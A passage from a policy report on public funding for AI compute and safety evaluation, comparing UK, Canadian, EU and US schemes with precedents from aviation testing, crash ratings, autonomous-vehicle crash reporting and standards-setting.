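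Officials can interrupt other users' work for urgent national needs, and the roadmap mentions security emergencies as an example. That might give AISI extra capacity if a dangerous model appeared, but the rule covers all urgent needs, including public health.

#### The start-ups

Sovereign AI chose its first six recipients of computing time in April 2026, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*:

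- Prima Mente builds biological models to study brain diseases.
- Twig Bio designs microbes for manufacturing.
- Cosine makes coding agents for defence and other regulated industries.
- Cursive is developing agents that keep learning from use.
- Odyssey trains models to simulate the physical world.
- Doubleword sells software for running AI models, including tools that let customers audit them.

None of them is mainly a safety or testing company, although Doubleword, with its auditing tools, comes close. Some of their work could also create new things to test. For example, agents that keep learning after release may behave differently from the version an evaluator examined.

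By June the fund had allocated over 3 million GPU hours to start-ups. It then doubled the amount available after receiving more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU hours (Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026)). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply 67 million GPU hours, even with no other users.

Safety has a small place in the fund's plans. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists "trust & assurance" as one of six focus areas for computing time. It also describes a £100 million scheme through which public bodies buy new AI products from small companies. One of the scheme's first four challenges asks for ways to assess and reduce the risks of AI agents. If the money were split equally among the four, £25 million would go to safety, though the challenge's stated aim is to help organisations adopt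 agents sooner.

The fund has also invested in testing for the armed forces. In November 2026 it joined a $70 million funding round for Agon, which is building a simulated battlefield for autonomous defence systems. The simulator serves both safety and capability, because engineers can use it to check that a system still works when an enemy jams its communications and to train the system to fight better.

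The October Budget may also have given evaluation more money. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reported about two days earlier that AISI would get £120 million and Sovereign AI an extra £60 million. Sovereign AI's increase was actually £140 million, so the AISI figure may have changed too. The £120 million also equals exactly two years of AISI's existing budget, so it is unclear how much of it was new.

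### Canada, the EU and the United States

Canada uses three of the four methods. Its December 2024 strategy divided C$2 billion into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help small firms pay for computing time. The last fund covers a larger share of the bill if the firm uses a Canadian service, which is meant to keep some of the money in the country.

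The first data centre award shows how hard that is. The government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models, towards a C$725 million project. Cohere then hired CoreWeave, an American cloud company, to provide the data centre. The public money supports a Canadian developer and a data centre in Canada, but an American operator earns revenue from the centre and equips it with American chips.

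The EU's AI factories are public supercomputers with staff who help companies use them. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million. The EU paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia shared the rest. Eviden, a French company, built the machine with around 24,000 Nvidia chips, so Europe kept some of the construction work but bought the most valuable parts from the United States.

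Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time at the AI factories for almost any kind of AI development. In an early competition, four European companies won a shared 8 million hours to train language models. The planned gigafactories would be much bigger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors would supply most of the money. Public investment in a gigafactory would also guarantee some demand, because the EU and national governments would use part of the capacity.

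The American scheme for researchers, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), gave safety the most explicit priority. It began as an NSF-led pilot in January 2024. Its early calls for proposals favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with health care and the environment, and the first 35 projects included research on detecting faked media. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. The pilot instead relied on existing government computers and gifts from companies, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.

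The White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to be spent on research awards, datasets and facilities, according to Kovac. The pledge is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Kovac also described a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Under that rule, a safety project's chances of getting funded would depend heavily on who was in office.

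The Department of Energy, which leads the mission, is acquiring supercomputers without paying their full price by sharing them with companies. In October 2025 it announced a $1 billion partnership with the chip maker AMD to build two at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The companies contribute equipment and capital, the laboratory provides the site and electricity, and both sides use the machines. Taxpayers pay less up front but get less of the computing time.

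### Compared with private spending

Public spending on computing is tiny beside private spending. DSIT's roadmap put the largest cloud companies' spending commitments on computing infrastructure at over $300 billion for 2025. DSIT expects annual investment in AIRR to reach over £300 million in 2029, roughly 1/750 of what those companies committed for 2025. In Britain, private companies invested £44 billion in AI data centres in one year, more than 100 times the average annual cost of the government's £2 billion computing plan.

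An allocation from AIRR would therefore make almost no difference to the work a leading developer does. A cluster of 100,000 chips produces a million GPU hours in ten hours. The British rules mostly avoid giving time to such companies by favouring universities and small firms.

Universities, by contrast, can't raise billions from investors, and their research grants rarely cover months of time on thousands of chips. Hemmadi reported that in 2022 Canada's public computing provider received applications for nearly five times as much GPU time as it had. Researchers ask for more GPU time when it is free, and one who would have paid for 10,000 hours may request 100,000. Still, few university departments could have bought even a small part of what AIRR offers, so most of the work they do with it probably wouldn't have happened otherwise.

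Small companies are in between. In the open access call, computing time can make up at most 70 percent of the cost of a small company's early-stage research project, and at most 45 percent once the work is closer to a product. On a £1 million project, the limit is £700,000 or £450,000, and the company pays the rest. The lower limit makes sense because private investors are more willing to fund work that will soon earn money. But as with the British vehicle grants, a company's contribution may be money it would have spent anyway.

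#### A lottery that could measure the effect

In the British open access call, applicants score one another's proposals, and officials then choose partly at random among the good ones. The British cloud scheme also planned to draw lots if it got too many applications. Companies that lose a lottery should be much like those that win, so comparing the two would show how many projects go ahead without public help. This is a stronger design than Howell's comparison of narrow winners and losers, because only chance separates the groups.

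Unsuccessful applicants to the cloud scheme are expected to take part in surveys and interviews. With about 20 winners, comparing them with rejected companies could detect only large effects, and the rejected companies may not reply. The open access call is larger, so it would be better suited to this comparison.

Officials normally score each application to the cloud scheme on several criteria, including additionality (the difference the money would make). If demand far exceeds supply, they instead filter applications by national benefit and readiness, then draw lots. This is odd because they stop considering additionality when they have the most applicants to choose from.

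#### Shares in companies that others want to fund

The investments look less likely than the computing time to have paid for work that would not have happened otherwise. In 2026 the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, invested $20 million in Ineffable Intelligence, a London company trying to build superintelligence. The funding round raised $1.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and Sequoia, so the bank supplied less than 2 percent. Sovereign AI added an undisclosed amount. If that was within its usual range, the round would almost certainly have gone ahead without public money.

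Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol, is a similar case. In November 2026 it raised more than £500 million, at a valuation of over £5 billion, from Sovereign AI, the British Business Bank and private investors such as CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company (Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026)). A £10 million investment would have been at most 2 percent of the round.

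These deals aren't necessarily subsidies. If the government pays the same price for its shares as private investors do, taxpayers get fair value and may make a profit. But if private investors are willing to pay that price, the company could probably have raised the money without the government.

Ministers also want to keep companies in Britain. Public backing may help, especially when it comes with fast visas and government contracts, but as with Nissan's research, moving work to Britain doesn't make it safer. In some of the computing awards, Sovereign AI also obtained a right of first refusal, which lets it invest before others when the company next raises money. This is an inexpensive way to stay involved, but the fund will normally still have to pay for its shares, so the right is not in itself a return on the free computing time.

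The case for additionality is stronger for Sovereign AI's shared datasets. Its £8 million for OpenBind, for example, supports an open dataset on how drug molecules attach to proteins. As with the safety datasets in Wayve's grant, a single company would have little reason to pay for data that its rivals could use.

#### Competing for the same chips

When chip makers can sell everything they produce, a government that buys 5,000 chips leaves 5,000 fewer for other customers. Total AI research may then rise by less than the amount done on the public machine, much as Goolsbee found that part of research funding went to higher pay for scientists. If the chips would otherwise have gone to one company building a more powerful model and now go to another, the public money mainly changes who does the work. Safety could still benefit if they go to evaluators instead.

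### Does the money go back to the suppliers?

Critics have argued since before NAIRR began that public computing schemes help the companies whose power they are supposed to reduce. In 2021 the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research organisations in New York, made this case to the federal task force designing NAIRR. They expected it to rent its infrastructure from the largest technology companies. A programme meant to open up AI research would then pay those companies and make researchers more dependent on their systems.

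The flow of money supports part of this. Every pound spent on British cloud credits goes to a cloud provider, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners. Nvidia can gain from Ineffable both as an investor and as a likely supplier of chips.

But paying a supplier is not the same as subsidising it, because the buyer gets something in return, as a hospital does when it buys a scanner from a large manufacturer. Nvidia also has far bigger customers than AIRR, so the British government's orders probably don't affect its plans. These orders would subsidise an incumbent if officials overpaid, or if the purchase made it harder for new companies to compete.

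The second possibility is more serious. Researchers who learn on Nvidia's chips write software for them, and moving that software to another maker's chips takes time, so they ask for more Nvidia chips in their next grant application. Donated credits can have the same effect, which is one reason to be wary of those in the NAIRR pilot, even though they cost taxpayers nothing.

The British government has tried to avoid relying on one supplier. AIRR's partners include three competing chip makers, and the £150 million advance purchase is for companies with new designs. AIRR's next machine will combine different kinds of chips, according to the UK government's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. A start-up with an untested chip has trouble finding its first large customer, so these orders are more likely to make a difference than another order placed with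 Nvidia. They still fund capabilities, since cheaper chips make every kind of AI cheaper.

Supporters of public computing make three main replies to the critics, one of which is that it gives researchers some independence. A university team that rents chips can publish embarrassing findings about a language model without asking its developer, whereas a team that relies on the developer for free access may hesitate. Researchers keep this independence even if the chips come from a large company, provided the supplier has no say over which projects get time. Their independence is weaker when the developer also owns the cloud service, as Google does.

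Another reply is that public computing power would make Britain more resilient. In September 2026 British technology executives asked the government to invest £20 billion in domestic AI, warning that the country could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is 40 times the Sovereign AI fund's original size, and companies like theirs would probably receive some of the money. Yang Li, a co-founder of Cosine, said that with AIRR "Britain stops renting its AI future from abroad". A machine in Bristol would keep running if an American cloud company cut off its British customers, but its chips are American too, and Britain would need Washington's permission to replace them if the United States restricted exports. Public ownership protects against a sudden loss of service for a few years, until the chips wear out or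 become obsolete.

For safety, the most important reply is that evaluators can use the same machines. A government can change who uses a supercomputer by rewriting the allocation rules, but it can't turn a grant it has already given a company into safety testing. Reserving a tenth of Isambard-AI for independent safety research would provide nearly 5 million GPU hours a year, more than Sovereign AI had given to start-ups by June 2026 if its total was close to the 3 million announced. At the assumed price of £2 an hour, the computing time that other users would have to give up would be worth less than £10 million a year.

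Extra computing time would help evaluators most with models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because anyone can run and modify these models on a public machine. The most advanced commercial models run only on their developers' systems, so evaluators also need the companies' permission to test them.

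## Test facilities, crash ratings and accident data

Evaluation infrastructure takes three forms, which differ in who sees the results. A company that hires a wind tunnel or a test track usually keeps the results private. A crash-rating programme tests products and publishes the scores. Accident records show what happens once people use a product, and may go to a regulator, researchers or the public.

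### Wind tunnels that made aircraft faster

The US government paid for aviation test facilities before it certified any aircraft. In 1927, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, opened a wind tunnel in Virginia with an airstream 20 feet across, wide enough to test a full-size fuselage with its engine running.

Many aircraft engines of the time stuck out into the wind so that air could cool them, which caused a lot of drag. NACA's engineers tried a series of metal covers, called cowlings, until they found a shape that cut the drag and still cooled the engine. It raised the top speed of an army Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour. NACA published the results, and manufacturers soon adopted the design.

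Few manufacturers of the 1920s could have built a wind tunnel like NACA's, so the tests probably would not have happened without public money. The cowling may have been less dependent on NACA, because at about the same time Hubert Townend, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, developed a ring around the engine that served a similar purpose. Without NACA, American aircraft might have become faster only a little later, thanks to this other public laboratory.

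NACA also studied spins and ice on wings, which killed many pilots, but its best-known result was a gain in speed and range that every manufacturer could use. Shared testing of this kind doesn't favour one company over another, or safety over capability.

### Britain's testbeds for self-driving vehicles

Before paying for testbeds, the British government asked industry and researchers what they needed, and summarised the 53 responses in *UK Testing Ecosystem for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Respondents generally thought that new purpose-built sites would attract press coverage but duplicate existing facilities, risk "immediate obsolescence" and fail to reproduce a busy city street. One estimate put the cost of a new off-road motorway track at £100 million, the whole budget.

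The government decided to improve existing test sites between London and Birmingham. Innovate UK's *Results of Competition* (2017) lists four winners of a competition for £55 million in funding.

| Testbed | First-named member | Project cost | Proposed grant | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Mobility Living Lab, London | TRL, a transport research company | £19.2m | £13.4m | 70% |
| Millbrook-Culham | Millbrook Proving Ground | £10.0m | £6.9m | 69% |
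| Trusted Intelligent CAV | HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle testing company | £26.0m | £13.0m | 50% |
| UK Central, in Coventry and Birmingham | University of Warwick | £25.3m | £17.6m | 69% |
| Total | | £80.5m | £50.9m | 63% |

All four organisations in the second column had responded to the consultation. The owner of a test track has a reason to advise against building a new one, so the warning about obsolescence was partly self-interested. It may still have been right, given what a new track would have cost. But the government had taken advice from established testing organisations and then paid them to upgrade their sites.

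As with the vehicle grants, companies generally claimed half their costs, but HORIBA MIRA claimed only 40 percent of its £20.4 million share. It might have paid for some of the upgrade anyway, because carmakers were already hiring its tracks and would soon want to test automated vehicles on them.

The case for additionality was stronger for small firms. One respondent said that a start-up with a new sensor would have to spend at least £500,000 on a vehicle to test it in, and that shared vehicles and equipment could cut this to £10,000 to £20,000. Another complained that carmakers who help small firms often end up controlling the results. The government promised access for everyone at "fair market rates". This stops a track's owner from turning away a rival, but it doesn't help a firm that can't afford the market rate. Respondents also suggested vouchers, and loans that small firms would repay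 once their products had developed.

It isn't clear how much anyone uses the testbeds. Zenzic's *CAM Testbed UK* lists eight sites but gives no figures for customers, days of testing or faults found. The four original testbeds all appear to survive in some form, though some have new names, so they did not become obsolete at once. One newer site, Catesby Tunnel, is a disused railway tunnel where engineers measure drag on moving cars, much as NACA did with aircraft.

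The public cost is also uncertain. Zenzic's *UK CAM Sector Timeline* describes £102 million for the first four sites as government money, which is twice the grants proposed in the competition. The UK government brochure calls the same sum "development investment" without saying who paid. If half of it came from industry, the £151 million given earlier as the public total for evaluation falls to about £100 million.

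### American proving grounds without money

In late 2016 the US Department of Transportation tried to create a network of test sites without funding it. The department invited sites to apply for the title of Automated Vehicle Proving Ground. Designated sites had to appoint a safety officer and agree to share safety data that wasn't confidential (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016). The department chose ten of 64 applicants and announced them on 19 January 2017, the day before a new president took office (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2017).

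None of the ten proving grounds signed a data-sharing agreement or gave the U.S. Department of Transportation any test data, according to the department's later report to Congress, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*. The department also admitted that it couldn't justify choosing some sites over others. It dropped the proving-ground titles in October 2018, explaining in *Preparing for the Future of Transportation* that so much testing was under way that there was no need "to pick winners and losers". A driving-simulator laboratory in Iowa told The Gazette, a local newspaper, that losing its title was "really not an issue".

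The titles therefore had no additional effect, but they also cost almost nothing. The department's reason for dropping them was that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on the technology. That is a good argument against subsidising their tests, but it doesn't follow that the companies would share what they learned. Experience at the ten sites had just shown that they wouldn't do so in return for a title. The demonstration grants of 2019, by contrast, gave recipients a financial reason to share their data.

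### How a crash becomes a star rating

The best-known published tests are the New Car Assessment Programmes (NCAPs), which include NHTSA's star ratings and a European programme that began in 1997. In the American frontal test, a car hits a solid barrier at 35 miles per hour with dummies in the front seats. Sensors measure the forces on each dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs. NHTSA uses earlier injury research to convert each measurement into a probability of serious injury, then combines them:

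P = 1 − (1 − p_head)(1 − p_neck)(1 − p_chest)(1 − p_thigh)

Suppose the four probabilities are 2, 3, 4 and 1 percent. The chance of at least one serious injury is then 9.7 percent. Under the scale that NHTSA introduced for 2011 models, a chance below about 10 percent earns five stars, 10 to 15 percent earns four, and over 40 percent earns one. If the chest probability rose from 4 to 6 percent, the combined chance would be 11.5 percent and the car would lose a star. NHTSA combines the frontal result with side-impact and rollover results to get an overall rating.

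Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support the European programme, Euro NCAP. It scores cars in several areas, including pedestrian protection, and a car has to reach a minimum in every area to earn a given number of stars. Better airbags can't make up for a bonnet that injures pedestrians, which matters because pedestrians don't choose the car.

Crash ratings clearly affect car designs. When Euro NCAP published its first results, carmakers complained that the test was too severe for any car to earn four stars, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. The evidence that ratings affect buyers is weaker. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed after it got one star in 1997, and Rover soon stopped making it, but the car's basic design dated from 1980 and was already near the end of its life.

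Manufacturers may also improve only what the test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a test in which the front corner of a car on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated "good", the top rating, on the driver's side. Only one performed well enough for a "good" rating on the passenger's side. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side, and manufacturers strengthened that side too.

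### Whether higher-rated cars protect people better

A crash test is useful only if its results predict injuries on the road. This is hard to check because people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying collisions between two cars, because both drivers are then in the same crash.

Suppose both drivers are hurt in 100 collisions, only the driver of the higher-rated car is hurt in 40, and only the driver of the lower-rated car is hurt in another 100. That makes 140 injured drivers in the higher-rated cars and 200 in the lower-rated cars, so the risk of injury is 30 percent lower in the higher-rated cars.

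Three studies compared cars' crash-test ratings with what happened to their occupants in two-car collisions. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, examined nearly 400 fatal head-on collisions. When the cars weighed the same, a belted driver in the car with the better test score was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die. In 2002 Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found from Swedish police reports that cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30 percent safer than cars with two stars or no rating. Anders Kullgren and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2010 and found that the risk of death or serious injury was 23 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star ones. The risk of death alone was 68 percent lower, but with a margin of error of 32 percentage points either way.

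These large effects probably reflect better protection for the people inside. But a very stiff car may do well in the comparison partly by injuring the other driver. The method also uses only data from crashes, so it can't detect whether people in safer cars crash more often, as Peltzman would have predicted. And the ratings may not have caused the better protection, because the law, competition and new technology were also pushing carmakers towards safer designs.

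### Late updates, and testing that insurers pay for

Test methods go out of date as cars change. Many new cars can brake by themselves or warn a driver who drifts out of lane, yet NHTSA's ratings have shown only a tick for each of four such features. GAO's *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024) found that NHTSA had been working on updating the ratings programme for more than a decade and had missed its own deadlines. In December 2024 the agency added four more features and published a ten-year plan. As of August 2025, GAO was still waiting for an update on a system that would score the features instead of just ticking them.

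The delay matters because features with the same name can work very differently. It also gives manufacturers less reason to improve them, since a car that barely earns a tick looks the same as one that stops much sooner.

The insurer-funded IIHS changes its tests more often, and its results also predict deaths. Its researchers found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-impact test were about 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". This is evidence against publicly funding crash ratings, at least where insurers are willing to provide them. IIHS and NHTSA crash many of the same models, so some of NHTSA's spending may pay for information that buyers would have had anyway.

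NHTSA's ratings programme began more than fifteen years before IIHS's and may have shown insurers that ratings worked. IIHS also relies on government crash records to check whether its tests predict what happens in real crashes. If a government had to choose between the ratings and the records, it would do better to keep the records, because no insurer could compel companies to provide them.

### Learning from near misses in aviation

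In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first ran its own programme for reporting mistakes, but pilots didn't want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead, with FAA funding. It removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

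NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System reveals individual hazards, such as a confusing runway sign. It can't show whether they are becoming more common, because an increase in reports might only mean that more people are reporting. A private firm would have found it hard to set up the system, since only the FAA could promise not to punish people who filed reports.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, tries to measure progress. It grew out of a 1997 national goal to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The FAA says the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

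"Fatality risk" here weights each crash by the share of people on board who die. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and one that kills 10 of 100 people counts as 0.1. Analysts add these up and divide by the number of flights. The 83 percent improvement therefore reflects every cause, and the FAA credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. Crashes are so few that one more or fewer can change the result a lot.

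To choose safety measures, CAST's analysts review past accidents and judge how likely each measure would have been to prevent them. Suppose a cockpit warning would prevent 80 percent of a type of accident that makes up a quarter of the risk, and half the fleet has the warning. The estimated reduction in risk is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10 percent. This method is a sensible way to set priorities, but its estimates are weak evidence of what a measure achieved, because the group that chose the measure also judged how well it would work.

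Good records don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found, from data available before the crash, that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they had been much closer.

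### The crash-reporting order for automated driving

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds after it turns off. The requirement also covers partial automation, in which the driver must stay alert. NHTSA uses the reports mainly to look for defects that might justify a recall.

The programme nearly ended. In late 2024 an adviser group to the incoming president recommended scrapping it, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). The department kept it but relaxed the rules from June 2025, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

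- Companies have five days instead of one to report a death, a hospital visit or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.
- They no longer have to report most minor crashes in which another vehicle hits theirs and the damage is $1,000 or less.
- For partial automation, a tow is no longer enough by itself to require a report.
- Only one company has to report each crash, unless another knows something materially different.

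NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* argues that little was lost, because the agency's staff often didn't follow up for several days and companies usually contacted them directly after a notable crash. It estimates that about 110 companies will file a total of 9,574 reports a year, each taking two hours. The labour would cost $2.4 million a year, or about $22,000 per company, and the total time is 39 percent less than under the old rules. Small companies with few vehicles should have fewer crashes to report.

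Consumer Reports objected that the changes don't do much about companies that fail to report. The order does allow fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and NHTSA has enforced it. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million after failing to report that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The order will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

The data are also messy. NHTSA warns that several companies may have reported the same crash with different details. Jang (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026) found that Waymo and Cruise described driverless operation differently, so a search for Waymo's term would return 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Companies write the descriptions themselves, and 7.5 percent of the injury crashes looked too minor for a police report because the companies didn't mention the injury.

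The biggest omission is mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not how far their vehicles drove, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most companies.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

IIHS used the mileage that Waymo voluntarily publishes to make the most careful independent comparison so far of Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes the method. Making the two sets of crash records comparable took a lot of work, because drivers don't report about half of all crashes to the police, whereas companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage.

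The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which the automation was off, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They then kept the 22 percent that they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

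Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but that figure is based on few crashes.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271 million miles to June 2026. They show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95 percent, from about 58 to 3. The company adjusts the human rate for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but not for time of day. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that it assumes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

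Insurance claims show a similar pattern, and they come from people who say a car harmed them rather than from Waymo's crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those of the general driving population and 90 percent lower than those of drivers of the newest cars, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The comparison with the newest cars removes some of the advantage Waymo gets from its modern fleet.

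#### What could be wrong with the comparison

All these rates depend on the company's own mileage figures, but a small error wouldn't change them much. If the true mileage were a tenth lower than IIHS assumed, the reduction would be 64 percent instead of 68. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million, which is hard to believe of a service with paying customers in several cities.

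Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the automated car, so it had no passengers to injure. Among crashes of similar severity, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28 percent to 44, so empty seats account for about two-fifths of the gap. Some of Waymo's reduction in injuries therefore probably comes from carrying fewer people rather than from driving better, but empty seats don't explain why it has fewer crashes of all kinds.

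Jang also avoided the need for mileage data by comparing types of crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up 19 to 56 percent as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share for driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually in front. This method covers every company, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

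The record also mixes many versions of Waymo's software, and the Congressional Research Service notes that an update can change how a car performs. Even so, the fewer crashes, fewer insurance claims and different pattern of crashes suggest that Waymo's cars were very likely safer than the average human driver where they operated.

That conclusion doesn't extend to the rest of the industry. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate for either. Companies with good records have more reason to publish their mileage than companies with bad ones, so if publication remains voluntary, the public will mostly get data from the safest companies.

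NHTSA's other voluntary schemes have a similar weakness. Since 2017, only 33 companies have given it an assessment of how they handle safety, and 24 of these are public, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency is also paying for better ways to test the vehicles. NHTSA (2026) describes research on worn or damaged sensors, on mixing virtual objects with real ones on a test track, and on independent recorders that officials could use to check company data.

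### Comparing the three forms

| Programme | Cost | Additionality | Small firms | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACA's wind tunnels | Public | High for the tests, less for the cowling | Could use published results | Small beside the gain in speed |
| British testbeds | £51m of public money towards £81m | Mixed, since the tracks already existed | Access at market rates | Not measured |
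| American proving-ground titles | Almost nothing | None | Little benefit | None |
| Crash ratings | New tests for every redesign | Moderate, since insurers fund similar tests | A small maker can earn the same stars | Drivers of higher-rated cars less likely to die |
| Aviation incident reports | Public | High | Anyone in aviation can report | Probably positive, but hard to isolate |
| Crash-reporting order | $2.4m a year in company labour, plus officials' time | High, as the only national source | Fewer vehicles mean fewer reports | Helps find defects, but no estimate of injuries avoided |

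Crash records look like the best value. The grants for four British testbeds would pay for more than twenty years of the labour that companies spend on crash reports. The reporting order also covers what the vehicles do on real roads, which no track can fully reproduce. Adding mileage to the reports would probably cost little, because companies already log it. They might object that it reveals how fast they are expanding, but Waymo publishes its figures by city and has kept growing.

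But accident records come too late for the people in the first crashes, and they favour companies whose cars have already driven many miles. On Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A newcomer would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one to be 95 percent confident of beating that rate. A start-up with twenty cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 14 years. Until it has that record, it can show outsiders that its cars are safe only through a track it can afford and a published test it can pass.

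## Writing safety standards

A company whose product has no accident record can follow a standard to show that it did the work specialists expect of a careful maker. Writing a standard costs a government very little. Companies bear most of the expense, first by sending engineers to committee meetings and later by complying with the standard.

### From proposal to legal effect

The standards for the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, follow the usual European process, which the European Commission described in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies, to write the standards. The national bodies appoint experts to a joint committee, which for AI is JTC 21. Its working groups revise drafts until they reach consensus, which normally means that no important group still firmly objects. Anyone can then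 comment through a public enquiry, after which the national bodies vote and CEN and CENELEC publish the text.

At this point the standard has no legal force. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. A company can prove compliance another way, but that usually takes longer and costs more.

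Buyers and insurers can make a standard hard to avoid even when no law requires it. An aircraft maker can refuse to buy a flight computer unless the software meets DO-178C. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began in the 1890s by testing electrical equipment with the backing of American fire insurers, who paid claims when such equipment caused fires.

The public cost is mostly officials' time and some grants. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21. The EU also gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups in standards work of every kind, including AI.

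Company experts' time costs more than the secretariat. Suppose 100 company experts each spend a fifth of their time on a committee, and each costs their employer €150,000 a year. The companies then contribute €3 million a year, ten times the cost of a two-person secretariat at the same pay. If 500 firms later spend €200,000 each on following the standard, compliance costs €100 million. These numbers are invented, but the ranking of the three costs is probably typical. Companies pay for their own experts because they want a say in the rules, so government funding for their attendance would mostly replace private money.

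### Aircraft software

In the early 1980s, aircraft makers were starting to rely on software. Airworthiness rules limited how often a dangerous failure could happen, but there was no agreed way to show that a program met the limit. Before spending years on development, makers wanted to know what evidence the FAA would accept. They also employed many of the people who understood the problem. RTCA brought makers and officials together, and they produced the first DO-178 in 1982.

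The current version, DO-178C, keeps the original approach of requiring more evidence where a failure would do more harm. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists the levels in the previous version, DO-178B, and the number of objectives for each.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
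|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Large reduction in safety margins | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Higher | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from simple arithmetic. A hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 possible catastrophic failures, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft. To keep the expected number of such failures to about one over the fleet's life, each must happen no more than once in a billion flight hours on average.

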